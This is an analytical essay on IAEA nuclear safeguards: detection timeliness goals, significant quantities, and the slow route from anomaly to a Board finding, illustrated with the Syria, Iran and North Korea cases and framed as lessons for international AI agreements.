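# Timely detection and slow investigation in nuclear safeguards, and what they imply for AI agreements

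## Who inspects, who decides, and which delays matter

Nuclear safeguards are the checks by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, verifies that states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. IAEA inspectors measure, sample, seal and film the material, and compare their findings with the state's reports. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, quotes the targets from the IAEA glossary then in use, which say that if a state abruptly removes separated plutonium or other material that it could put straight into a weapon, inspectors should notice within one month. The steps after detection can take far longer. In 2008 US officials accused Syria of having built a secret reactor, according to insider.gr's *Ο ΔΟΑΕ έκλεισε τον συριακό φάκελο*, a Greek news report. The IAEA's Board of Governors closed the resulting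 case on 9 September 2026.

The one month and the eighteen years are not quite comparable. The month is a target for detecting that material is missing, while the eighteen years were spent establishing what Syria had built, and for most of that time its government would not answer questions. The target also applies only to material that a state has declared. Syria had never declared its reactor, so no inspection schedule covered it. Even so, detecting a loss within a month gives little protection if nobody can act on it for years.

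People who design international agreements on AI look to this record because they would face the same sequence: somebody notices a sign that a developer has exceeded an agreed limit, the parties argue about what it means, and a political body has to decide. The IAEA has gone through that sequence repeatedly over half a century, in dated cases, working to written targets and against an estimate of how long it takes to make a nuclear weapon.

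### The treaty and the agreements under it

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. Its members fall into two groups, according to the IAEA's current *Safeguards Glossary* (2022). China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States count as nuclear-weapon states because they made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other member promises not to make or acquire such a device and accepts IAEA checks. In return, these states keep the right to civil nuclear energy, and all parties agree to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

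That bargain is a large part of why violations are slow to establish. A state may lawfully own tonnes of uranium and the plants to enrich it, so finding them doesn't prove a violation. The treaty prohibits a change of purpose. In *IAEA safeguards*, a paper for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, Carlson (2022) argues that "diversion" means using nuclear material for a prohibited purpose, whether or not anyone has physically moved it or the state had declared it. Inspectors have to infer the purpose from what they can measure.

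The treaty leaves the details of the checking to a separate comprehensive safeguards agreement, which each non-nuclear-weapon state concludes with the IAEA. The agreement is comprehensive because it covers all nuclear material in all peaceful activities on the state's territory or under its control anywhere. Nearly all of these agreements follow one template, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists know by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 28 of the template defines the system's objective as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" to weapons "or for purposes unknown", and the deterrence of diversion "by the risk of early detection".

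A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material from which making one nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out; the loss of a few grams is an accounting matter. The phrase "purposes unknown" means the IAEA does not have to find a bomb. As Carlson points out, inspectors are unlikely ever to see a finished weapon in a state that has promised not to build one, and a system that waited for such proof would be useless. The 1972 text gives no number for "timely". A group of technical advisers proposed figures in 1977, based on the time a state would need to turn the material into weapon parts.

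The drafters also protected the inspected state. Under the template, the IAEA must avoid hampering the state's economic development, may request only the minimum information it needs, must keep commercial secrets, and may send only inspectors whom the state has accepted. These terms are reasonable for an honest government, and the treaty probably could not have attracted so many members without something like them. But a government that is hiding something can use them to gain time.

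The IAEA's Board approved the model Additional Protocol in 1997, after inspectors had found undeclared material and activities in states that already had comprehensive agreements. A state that accepts this supplementary agreement reports more about its nuclear industry and opens more places to inspectors, generally at 24 hours' notice, so that the IAEA can look for undeclared material and activities as well as check the state's declarations.

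### Who does what

The IAEA's permanent staff, the Secretariat, collects the evidence. The Director General, who heads the Secretariat, appoints the inspectors, the Board approves them, and the state they will inspect must then agree. Inspectors take measurements on site. Their colleagues in Vienna compare the results with satellite images, trade data, scientific papers and information volunteered by other governments, and a standing evaluation group for each state judges whether all the evidence is consistent. The IAEA must also send the state a written statement of what each inspection found, usually within 60 days. That statement is preliminary, because the evaluation may still be going on. This routine reporting can take twice as long as the one-month target for detecting a diversion, although the staff can raise an urgent question sooner.

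Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's founding Statute, inspectors report any non-compliance they find to the Director General, currently Rafael Grossi. The Director General must then pass the report to the governments on the Board.

The Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, decides whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement. Diplomats cast the votes on instructions from their capitals. If the Board finds a breach, it must call on the state to remedy it "forthwith" and report the case to the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. By mid-2022, on Carlson's count, it had reported six states: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria.

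The Board can act without proof of a weapons programme. Under paragraph 19 of the template, it may report a state when the IAEA "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". If the Board needed proof, a state could delay a decision for as long as it withheld the evidence. In urgent cases, paragraph 18 also lets the Board demand a particular action from the state "without delay", even during a formal dispute over the agreement.

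Enforcement lies mostly with the Security Council, which can impose sanctions that bind all UN members or authorise the use of force. The Board's own powers are modest. It can cut off IAEA assistance, for instance, and the IAEA can suspend a member's rights. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a measure, and these are the same five countries that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states.

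A suspicion therefore passes from the inspectors, who see the evidence first but have no power to act on it, to the Director General, then to the Board, and finally to the Council, which has the most power. Inspection planners have a figure for detection time, but neither the Statute nor the template sets a number of days for these later steps. The drafters wrote "forthwith" and "without delay" instead, and they also required the Board to give the accused state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it before making a report under paragraph 19.

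One reason may be that the founders did not expect to need this part of the safeguards system often. In a booklet on safeguards, the IAEA described itself chiefly as an international auditor whose work dispels distrust between states. It also mentioned its role as a warning system, but added that this role was relevant in very few cases, if any.

### An anomaly, a finding and a resolution

News reports often run together three events that can lie years apart.

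An anomaly is an observation that does not fit what a state has declared and needs explaining. Examples in the IAEA's glossary include unreported changes to a plant, a significant gap between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material, signs of tampering with a camera or seal, and a refusal to let inspectors into a place they have a right to enter. None of these is yet a violation. Records and measurements often differ for innocent reasons, because every measurement of nuclear material has some error, so inspectors set statistical thresholds that keep false alarms rare.

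A finding of non-compliance is the Board's formal decision that a state has breached its safeguards agreement. The governments on the Board make it by vote or by consensus. The IAEA's glossary defines non-compliance as a state's violation of its obligations under its agreement, which would include a late report. Carlson argues that the term must mean a more serious breach, one that goes to the purpose of the agreement, because otherwise it would make no sense to refer it to the Security Council. He also notes that the member states have never agreed on a definition. This lets the Board judge complicated cases on their merits, but it also lets the accused state and its allies on the Board dispute whether a breach counts as non-compliance.

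A resolution here means the point at which the IAEA says that its questions have been answered or are closed. (The Board's written decisions are also called "resolutions".) A resolution may come long after a finding. If it comes first, there will probably be no finding.

Syria had all three. The suspicion became public in 2008. In June 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance, although Bashar al-Assad's government had never fully answered the IAEA's questions. The answers came only after his fall. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board resolves issues over past Syrian nuclear activities*, the IAEA declared all its outstanding questions resolved in a report from Grossi to member states. The Turkish article *UAEA Yönetim Kurulu, Esed rejimi döneminden kalan Suriye'nin nükleer dosyasını kapattı* dates that report to 1 September 2026. Eight days later the Board terminated its 2011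 decision.

How long the case lasted depends on which event starts the clock. *Syria says IAEA decision closes 15-year safeguards file* (2026), from Syria's state news agency SANA, gives 15 years, which fits a count from the finding in June 2011. The Associated Press story *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe* (2026), published in the Los Angeles Times, gives "almost two decades", which fits a count from the Israeli air strike that destroyed the building in 2007. Both are fair descriptions, but the about three years between the accusation and the finding are more useful for setting time limits. The finding gave other governments a formal decision they could act on, although the full explanation took another fifteen years.

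### Detection, settlement and response

The path from a violation to an effective countermeasure has three stretches. Detection time runs from the violation to the first sign of it that inspectors notice. Settlement time runs from that sign to a decision that somebody can act on, whether or not every question has an answer by then. Response time runs from the decision to the moment when countermeasures take effect, which for sanctions can be long after the vote. An inspection system can stop a violator only if

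detection time + settlement time + response time < the time the violator needs.

The time on the right-hand side also starts at the violation and ends when the violator has what the agreement prohibits. It is shorter if the violator has already done most of the work lawfully.

Suppose a state needs six months to build a weapon and inspectors notice the violation after one. That leaves five months to argue over the finding, reach a decision and carry out the countermeasure. If the argument alone takes three years, as it did over Syria, even instant detection would not help, because it would add only one month. Likewise, a Board that could decide in a day would be too late if inspectors first noticed the violation in month seven.

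The IAEA uses the term "detection time" differently. In the 2022 glossary, it is an estimate of the time *available* for detecting a step towards a weapon, used in planning to help set how often inspectors visit. In the older edition that Cochran quotes, it was the longest time that may pass between a diversion and its detection. This was supposed to correspond roughly to conversion time, the IAEA's estimate of how long a state needs to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. If inspectors may take about as long to notice a diversion as the state takes to make the parts, they can use up nearly all of the time on the right-hand side of the inequality before anyone begins to argue about the finding.

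Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, made this complaint about weapon-usable material in 2005. He wrote that the periods in question are too short for diplomatic pressure to stop a state from finishing a weapon, and too short even for the IAEA's staff to write a report and the Board to send it to the Security Council.

In the IAEA's defence, its estimate of conversion time is deliberately pessimistic. The agency assumes that the state already has every secret workshop it needs, has rehearsed the process with substitute materials, and has built and tested all the non-nuclear components. It also leaves out the time needed to transport the material and assemble the device. A less prepared state will take longer, giving others more time to act. But how much longer is a guess about a secret programme, and it would be rash to base a settlement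 procedure on that guess.

The other defence is deterrence, which paragraph 28 lists alongside detection. A government that expects to be caught, and to suffer the consequences for many years, may decide not to start even if it could finish before anyone stopped it. On this view, a system that doesn't satisfy the inequality can still serve its purpose.

less reassuring than it sounds, because it works only on a government that still fears punishment once it has succeeded, and a state that already holds a nuclear weapon is much harder to punish than one that is still building it.

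## Setting a detection goal from the time needed to make a weapon

The 1972 template sets a goal of timely detection of significant quantities but gives no figures for "timely" or "significant". The job of supplying them went to the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of technical experts that advises the IAEA. According to Cochran, the group worked for several years and decided it needed figures for the quantity of material, the time allowed for detection, the probability of detecting a diversion, and the probability of a false alarm. In 1977 it sent its estimates to the IAEA's Director of Safeguards, describing them as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not requirements. The IAEA accepted them on those terms. The agency later added them to its glossary, and the 2001 and 2022 editions give the same quantities and conversion times.

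### How much material, and how fast

A significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. Uranium counts as highly enriched when at least 20% of it is uranium-235. Below 20%, a significant quantity is 75 kg of uranium-235, roughly the amount in 10 tonnes of natural uranium, which is about 0.7% uranium-235. The figures allow for material lost in processing, and the IAEA warns against confusing them with critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction.

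The higher figure for low-enriched uranium makes sense because further enrichment leaves some of the uranium-235 behind in the waste. But it is a crude average. Cochran calculates that 375 kg of uranium at the 20% boundary, which contains 75 kg of uranium-235, would yield 79 to 80 kg of weapon-grade uranium. That is about three significant quantities of highly enriched uranium, although the material counted as only one before enrichment.

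He also thinks the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too high. His organisation estimates that a state with modest technical skill needs 6 kg of plutonium or 16 kg of highly enriched uranium for a 20-kiloton weapon, and a highly skilled one needs 3 kg or 5 kg. This matters for timing too, since the goals concern the loss of one significant quantity. If a bomb takes less, a state could divert enough for one without reaching the amount inspectors aim to detect.

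The next step is to estimate the conversion time of each material. The table lists these times beside the timeliness goals from the IAEA's 2001 glossary.

| Starting material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, as oxides, other compounds, fresh mixed fuel or scrap | Same | 1–3 weeks | One month |
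| The same, in irradiated fuel | Same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The time needed to make a weapon rises with the work left to do. A state that has metal needs only to cast and machine it. If it has a compound, it must first reduce the compound to metal. If it has irradiated fuel, it must separate the plutonium behind heavy shielding because the fuel is so radioactive. If it has low-enriched uranium, it must enrich it further.

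All of these estimates assume a fully prepared state, with its workshops already built. The 2001 glossary also assumes the state follows a plan to finish at least one device before anyone finds out.

Cochran checked the IAEA's figure of 7 to 10 days for metal against the uranium bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima. The Americans had built and tested the non-nuclear parts before they had all the uranium, just as the IAEA assumes. Cochran infers from the dates of the last shipments that Los Alamos made the final uranium components in nine days or less. So the figure is realistic for a well-prepared state, even with the technology of 1945.

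The assumption about workshops has a larger effect. Cochran cites an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study of a small, hastily built plant for extracting plutonium from spent fuel. The plant would start up four to six months after construction began and produce its first 10 kg of plutonium about a week later. A Sandia study put the lead time at about eight months with six technicians. The IAEA's estimate of one to three months for irradiated fuel assumes that the plant already exists, so anyone who could show that no such plant existed would gain roughly four to eight months.

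### From conversion time to a goal

The IAEA turns conversion times into detection goals by sorting material into three categories. The first two are irradiated and unirradiated direct-use material, which can go into a weapon without further enrichment or transmutation in a reactor. The third is indirect-use material, which covers everything else. Each category has one goal, roughly in line with its conversion times.

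In practice, each goal equals or slightly exceeds the top of its range. The goal is one month where the range ends at three weeks, three months where it ends at three months, and one year where it ends at twelve months. Metal shares the one-month goal with compounds, although a state can convert metal in a third of that time. A single goal for the whole category is simpler to administer, but the glossary gives no technical reason for it.

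### From a goal to a visit

The operator of a nuclear plant counts and measures all the nuclear material on site, usually once a year, and inspectors check the result. They add what came in to the opening stock, subtract what went out, and compare the total with the closing stock. The IAEA calls the difference material unaccounted for. A yearly check can serve a one-year detection goal. For direct-use material, inspectors also need to visit between full inventories, roughly monthly for unirradiated material and quarterly for spent fuel.

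The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), a report on Iran, records that inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant on 1–3 June 2026 for what the agency calls its regular quarterly verification there. That interval fits the three-month goal for irradiated fuel.

Inspectors who visit every month can still miss a loss because they check only a sample, so a detection goal has to set a probability of detection as well as a time limit. In 2001 the IAEA used two detection probabilities for checks on material accounts, 90% and 20%, and usually kept the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less. If inspectors came every month and each visit had an independent 20% chance of revealing a loss, the chance that they would notice it within three visits would be 49%, and on average they would need five. If each visit had a 90% chance, they would probably notice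 on the first.

The safeguards agreement also limits how often inspectors may come. The IAEA must keep routine inspections to the minimum that effective safeguards require, and may make no more than one a year at sites with less than 5 "effective kilograms" of nuclear material. This unit weights uranium by its enrichment and counts plutonium at its actual weight, so such a site holds less than one significant quantity of plutonium. Inspectors normally give at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at plants that have plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5%, and at least a week's notice elsewhere.

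Cochran wrote in 2005 that limited resources and resistance from member states kept the actual frequency of inspections below the goals.

To get more out of each visit, inspectors may make some routine inspections without notice. At fuel fabrication plants, operators can post data on their operations to a secure electronic mailbox, often daily. Inspectors then arrive on a random date at short notice to check the entries, so the operator has to commit to the figures before knowing when anyone will come. Where a plant handles large amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the agreement allows enough inspection effort for continuous coverage.

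### When the interval can be longer

The 2001 glossary permits longer goals in a state where the IAEA has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity. The IAEA can draw that conclusion only if the state has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol. The goals can be longer because a state with no secret plant would have to build one after taking the material, and the months of construction give inspectors extra time.

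The saving is reasonable, but it makes one check depend on another. The IAEA draws its conclusion after evaluating all the information it has and finding no indication of secret work. If that evaluation misses a hidden workshop, the state could make a weapon within the short conversion time while inspectors are still following the long schedule. The IAEA reviews its conclusions every year, which limits how long such a mistake could last if new evidence turns up.

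By 2022 the agency had taken this idea further, and it now writes a separate plan for each state, starting from the technically plausible routes by which that state could acquire material for a weapon. Planners then set performance targets, such as the probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period. In this kind of planning, detection time has its newer definition, the time *available* to notice a step along one of these routes.

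The 2022 glossary no longer has an entry for the timeliness goals, but they remain part of the safeguards system. The glossary's entry on inspection frequency still refers to "timeliness detection goals", and the inspection goal for a plant still has a timeliness component. Conversion time still determines the requirements for timely detection under the Safeguards Criteria, the standard verification activities that the IAEA developed between 1988 and 1995. The criteria assume that any state might have the means to convert diverted material, and they remain the main basis for planning where no state-level plan exists.

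So one month, three months and one year are now best read as the baseline from which the IAEA adjusts. Outsiders can no longer work out the actual interval for a particular country, because the plan for each state and its yearly schedule are internal documents. This makes it harder for them to judge whether the intervals are short enough. But the IAEA is freer to send inspectors where a diversion would matter most, and a government considering diversion cannot look up the schedule.

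### What the goals leave out

The timeliness goals concern *abrupt* diversion, in which a state removes a significant quantity at once or within a short time. A state can also take a little at a time. The IAEA looks for this mainly by checking the material balance between full inventories, and measurement error limits what it can detect. At a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel, the agency expects an uncertainty of about 1% when it closes the balance. Cochran's example is a pilot plant that processes 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year. About 1% of the fuel is plutonium, or 800 kg, so a 1% uncertainty in the balance is 8 kg, which is one significant quantity. In a plant ten times larger, he argues, a state could remove that amount in about a month without detection unless somebody informed on it. More frequent visits alone would not solve this, because the loss is within the measurement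 error.

The goals also don't cover undeclared sites, such as those in Syria and Iran, or set a deadline for explaining an anomaly. In 2001 the IAEA counted the inspection goal for a plant as fully attained only if inspectors had, among other things, resolved all anomalies involving at least one significant quantity "in a timely manner", but it didn't specify how long that was. The 2022 glossary leaves this condition out of its definition of the inspection goal. It lists a question left unresolved after follow-up as a possible anomaly, but sets no time after which a question counts as unresolved. An inspector who finds a gap in the accounts on day 29 has therefore met the one-month goal, even if the dispute over the gap lasts for years.

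### Is one month too long, or too short?

Cochran says the one-month detection goal is too long, because a state can turn metal into weapon parts in 7 to 10 days. He also says it is too short for diplomacy to work. The two criticisms seem to conflict. The second makes more sense if it refers to the conversion time behind the goal. Earlier detection always leaves more time for diplomacy, but conversion is so fast that even immediate detection would leave only days.

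The timing supports his argument. A state that removed metal the day after an inspection could have its weapon components on day ten, almost three weeks before the next scheduled visit.

One defence of the detection goals is that conversion time leaves out transport and assembly, so a state with finished components does not yet have a bomb. Cochran's chronology of the Hiroshima bomb gives an example of how long the process takes with those steps included. Oak Ridge probably had not produced enough uranium before 14 July 1945. The last components left for the Pacific on 26 July and reached the island of Tinian two days later, and the United States dropped the bomb on 6 August. The whole sequence, including the shipment to Los Alamos, the machining, the Pacific crossing and the final assembly, took about 23 days and would have fitted between two monthly inspections. The goals are supposed to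 cover even a government as ready as the United States was that summer, though few would be.

A better reply is that inspections can be unpredictable. The goal is an upper limit for planning, and a state that does not know when inspectors will come cannot count on having the full month. If they arrive on one random day in every 30, a state that needs ten days runs roughly a one-in-three risk of a visit before it finishes. Continuous inspection at the largest plants raises the risk much further. On this view, the schedule deters states by making the attempt risky, as paragraph 28 of the template asks. The IAEA admits that deterrence is "essentially non-quantifiable", but expects it to be stronger when the agency's ability to detect is greater.

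This reply justifies the one-month figure as a way to allocate inspectors, which is all the 1977 group claimed for it, but it does not show that anyone could stop a government that accepted the risk. A tighter goal would not solve this problem. Cochran recommends goals at the lower end of each conversion range, which for metal would mean about a week. That would gain about three weeks, and no case in the IAEA's history suggests that the Board and the Security Council could settle a dispute and respond in that time.

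Cochran seems to have seen this, because his main recommendation is to restrict the material. He argues that states without nuclear weapons should not hold a significant quantity of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and should not have enrichment plants or any but the smallest reprocessing facilities. He would stop the smaller reprocessing work as well. A state that starts from natural uranium or spent fuel and has no such plants needs much longer to make a weapon, which gives inspectors and diplomats much longer to act. These restrictions are politically difficult because Germany, the Netherlands and Japan all had such plants when he wrote, and the NPT protects the right to civil nuclear energy.

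Cochran's case against the one-year goal for low-enriched uranium is at least as important. Enrichment takes the most work at the start. In one of his calculations, a state starting from natural uranium would need 1,084 centrifuges of a mid-range design to produce one significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium in a year. It would need only 179 if it started from reactor fuel enriched to 4% and was willing to waste more of it. A plant that small is easy to hide, and he concludes that conversion could take weeks to months for a state with a secret plant. If so, a year is far too long wherever the IAEA cannot rule out such a plant.

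### Iran's 440.9 kilograms

On 13 June 2025 Israel began attacking nuclear facilities in Iran, and the IAEA stopped its verification work there. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on that day, as uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process as a gas. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. The agency estimated the other 8 kg from information Iran provided and the plants' past operating records.

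The calculation is short:

440.9 kg × 0.60 = 264.5 kg of uranium-235

264.5 kg ÷ 25 kg = 10.6 significant quantities

The result is slightly high if some of the material is below 60%. It is also a planning figure and does not mean that Iran had enough material for exactly ten bombs. Cochran's smaller quantities would give a larger number.

Iran's stock is a pure compound of highly enriched uranium, so it has a conversion time of one to three weeks and a detection goal of one month. Breakout time, the measure behind the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, differs from conversion time because it starts from the state's actual position and includes any enrichment still needed. The longer detection intervals are not available to Iran because it stopped applying its additional protocol in February 2021, and the IAEA says it cannot give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared material or activities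 until Iran applies the protocol again.

Counting from 13 June 2025, inspectors should have checked the stock by the middle of July. When the agency reported to the Board on 4 June 2026, 356 days had passed, nearly twelve times the one-month goal. The agency described verification of Iran's enriched uranium as "long overdue according to standard safeguards practice" and its lack of access as a matter of proliferation concern. Iran also had about 6,024 kg of uranium enriched up to 5%, or roughly four significant quantities, and the one-year deadline for checking that material was only days away.

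The delay began with Israel's attacks on Iran, which lasted until 24 June. The United States struck three nuclear facilities on 22 June, and by the end of the month the IAEA had decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures for resuming inspections in Cairo on 9 September, but Iran declared the agreement terminated on 20 November, the day the Board adopted a resolution asking for information on the uranium stockpile.

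In January 2026 the IAEA warned Iran that without reports and access it could not conclude that there had been no diversion. Iran answered on 2 February that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Four days later the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20% and 60%, and asked to check the inventory. Iran repeated its position the same day. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and the IAEA once more stopped its verification work.

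The 2022 glossary treats failure to attain a safeguards objective as a possible anomaly "regardless of the reason", and the IAEA maintains that Iran cannot suspend the safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Iran is right that nobody can run a normal inspection schedule at a site that is being bombed, and the IAEA calls the situation unprecedented. But the agency also confirms that the June 2025 strikes left 13 of the declared facilities unaffected.

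The IAEA knew from the first day that it had lost track of the material. Its one-month goal set when a check was due but gave it no way to make the check happen, which is a problem for anyone designing a similar system. According to the report of 4 June 2026, Bushehr was the only declared nuclear site in Iran that inspectors had been able to visit during the reporting period. The agency had not concluded that Iran had diverted any of the enriched uranium, but it could not say how much there was, what form it was in, or where it was.

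## From an anomaly to a finding of non-compliance

Before an inspector's first suspicion can lead to a decision by the Board, somebody has to rule out a mistake, ask the state for an explanation, check it, and persuade enough governments that it is inadequate. Findlay (2015) traced this procedure through documents and interviews with IAEA staff in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, and concluded that no case had yet followed the straightforward path in the agency's Statute.

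### An unexplained building

Suppose an inspector at a declared fuel plant sees new pipes running into a building that does not appear on the state's drawings. According to Bytchkov and Carlson, in *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture*, safeguards rest on the assumption that a violation will leave such signs, in physical objects or in information, for inspectors to find. The pipes may be a sign of a violation, or they may only carry water. The inspector can ask the plant's operator or a government official on the spot, and a good answer can settle the matter the same day. Since the early 1990s, the IAEA has expected its inspectors to try this without automatically consulting headquarters in Vienna.

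If the answer is poor, the inspector returns to Vienna and briefs a section head, who reports to the division director and the Deputy Director General for safeguards. Every month this deputy gives the Director General a signed list of open discrepancies and anomalies. Most are minor, such as broken equipment. Meanwhile the IAEA group that evaluates the state considers the observation, and occasionally a "red team" of colleagues double-checks the group's conclusion. The IAEA controls the pace up to this point and could probably finish these steps within weeks.

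The safeguards department then writes to the state's nuclear regulator or foreign ministry, whichever the state has chosen. Findlay notes that the state may not reply. From this point on, the state largely controls the pace.

Inspectors can return to the declared plant within a day or a week. Getting into the building is harder, because routine inspections cover only "strategic points" that the IAEA and the state have agreed in advance. If the state has an additional protocol, the IAEA can ask to see the building, usually at a day's notice. Otherwise it must either persuade the state to allow a visit or request a special inspection. Findlay says the agency has sometimes called extra access a "visit" to make it less politically sensitive.

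The state can also delay inspectors. In the 1972 template, which the Federation of American Scientists publishes online, the state has 30 days to say whether it accepts a proposed inspector, and it may later object to one it has accepted. It has to issue visas "as quickly as possible". If a state keeps rejecting inspectors, the Director General can take the matter to the Board, which adds another step.

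Once inside, the inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths to pick up tiny particles of uranium or plutonium. The IAEA removes the names of the country and the site from these environmental samples, screens them for radioactivity and sends them to laboratories in its member states. It includes blind control samples to test the laboratories' accuracy.

Analysis of environmental samples has become slower. *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand* (Balsley, Humphrey and Baude, 2024), written by IAEA staff, reports that the number of samples doubled in a decade, from about 300 to 600 a year, while the network of laboratories barely grew. The agency's own laboratory can handle at most 20% of them. On average, a sample took a month longer to process than in 2019. The paper does not give the total processing time, but the extra month alone is as long as the detection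 goal for separated plutonium. The agency could presumably move an urgent sample to the front of the queue, but it cannot add capacity quickly, because a new laboratory typically needs two to five years to qualify.

If the particles match the plant's declared work, the matter may end there. If they don't, the department writes again, and the state may reply that it bought the equipment second-hand and the particles came with it. To check this, inspectors may need purchase records, interviews and another round of samples, any of which can raise new questions. In June 2022, the Director General told the Board that he still lacked credible explanations for uranium particles in Iran, and he repeated this in September (IAEA, 2023). The template does not specify how many inadequate answers amount to a refusal.

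The Director General decides when to stop asking the state for explanations and report to the Board. He may first call in the state's ambassador, write to a minister or travel to the capital, and he can brief the Board orally before putting anything in writing. The Board generally meets five times a year, in March, June and December and before and after the General Conference in September, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's factsheet *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Board of Governors* (2024). A report that just misses a meeting can therefore wait about three months, unless the Board holds an extra session.

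### Special inspections and the Board's urgent powers

The template contains three powers that can shorten this process. The first is the special inspection in paragraph 73, which the IAEA's staff can use themselves when the information from the state, including its explanations, "is not adequate for the Agency to fulfil its responsibilities". The staff do not have to claim that the state is lying. They can ask for access to records and places beyond the routine ones, including a building that the state has never declared.

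Paragraph 77 weakens this power. It requires the two sides to consult "forthwith", but the inspectors still need the state's agreement to enter any additional place. A dispute over access can go to arbitration. Each side names an arbitrator, and those two choose a third. If one side stalls, the other must wait 30 days at each stage before asking the President of the International Court of Justice to make the appointment. Two months can pass before there is a tribunal, and the template sets no deadline for its ruling.

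Under paragraph 18, the Board can demand urgent action without waiting for the arbitration. It first has to decide, on a report from the Director General, that the action is "essential and urgent" to verify that no diversion has taken place. The Board cannot force the state to comply. But once it has made the demand, the state can no longer use the excuse that the two sides are still discussing what the agreement means, so a refusal is much easier to treat as a breach.

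If the state still does not cooperate, the Board can use paragraph 19, which requires only that the IAEA be "not able to verify" that there has been no diversion. Proving a diversion would require inspectors to find the missing material or trace its use, and the state controls most of the evidence. Under paragraph 19, they need only show which records and places they asked for, why these mattered, and what the state withheld. Hiding evidence therefore strengthens the case against the state, and the Board can act without knowing whether material was diverted.

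The drafters also barred states from taking a paragraph 19 finding to arbitration, which would have been an obvious way to delay. They gave states some protection in return. The Board must consider how much assurance earlier inspections have provided and hear the state's reassurances, and it "may" report the state but does not have to.

Strictly speaking, a paragraph 19 finding concerns what the IAEA could not verify, while a finding of non-compliance concerns what the state did. The Board can make both on the same day, as it did with North Korea.

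### North Korea, 1992–1993

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement did not enter into force until 10 April 1992. In its first declaration, it reported a small amount of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. The dates below come from the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) and from a Security Council briefing by Hans Blix, then Director General, which the IAEA (1993) also published.

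| Date | Event | Days since the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| 4 May 1992 | North Korea declares its nuclear material | 0 |
| July 1992 | Inspectors' findings begin to conflict with the declaration | 58–88 |
| 11 and 14 September 1992 | IAEA officials briefly visit two suspected waste sites | 130–133 |
| 1 December 1992 | Talks in Vienna on the conflicting findings and another visit end | 211 |
| 9 February 1993 | Blix formally requests a special inspection | 281 |
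| 25 February 1993 | The Board calls access essential and urgent | 297 |
| 12 March 1993 | North Korea announces its withdrawal from the NPT | 312 |
| 1 April 1993 | The Board makes its finding of non-compliance | 332 |

Separating plutonium from spent fuel leaves radioactive waste, and the composition of the waste should match that of the plutonium. North Korea's samples did not match, and Blix compared them to two gloves from different pairs. The mismatch indicated that the country had plutonium it had not declared and waste the inspectors had not seen. The analyses also suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, not once. The analysts could not tell whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

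The IAEA nearly treated the first sign as too small to matter. According to Findlay, the initial difference was 60 grams, less than 1% of a significant quantity and below the 100 grams that the staff normally counted as a discrepancy. One inspector, Olli Heinonen, wanted to tell Director General Blix anyway, because he strongly suspected there was more and North Korea had been evasive even before it concluded its agreement. The staff argued for some time before they told Blix.

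The inspectors then looked for the waste, which is much harder to hide than the plutonium. Blix told the Security Council that each kilogram of separated plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. In September North Korea let two officials into what appeared to be a one-storey building with some military equipment inside. Satellite images, which the United Nations says came from the United States, later showed a lower floor hidden by landscaping. They also showed that during the autumn somebody was covering another site with earth, erasing the road to it and planting trees.

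Counting from July, the settlement time was eight to nine months. More than six of those months passed before Blix made a formal request. He had first sought an informal visit, hoping that North Korea would find it easier to accept than a special inspection, which the IAEA had never carried out at an undeclared site. In December North Korea's minister did not refuse the visit, but he said that taking samples would not be "normal" on it. In the following weeks his government objected that the site was military. The Board reached its finding 51 days after Blix made the formal request.

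On 25 February, after seeing the satellite images in a closed session, the governors adopted their demand for access without a vote and told Blix to report back within a month. On 10 March North Korea replied that it could not consider receiving inspectors during a US–South Korean military exercise, which had led it to declare a "state of semi war". Two days later it announced that it was leaving the treaty. Blix answered that withdrawal takes three months and that the safeguards agreement applied until then. On 19 March he warned that he would have to report non-compliance on 31 March if the inspectors still had no access.

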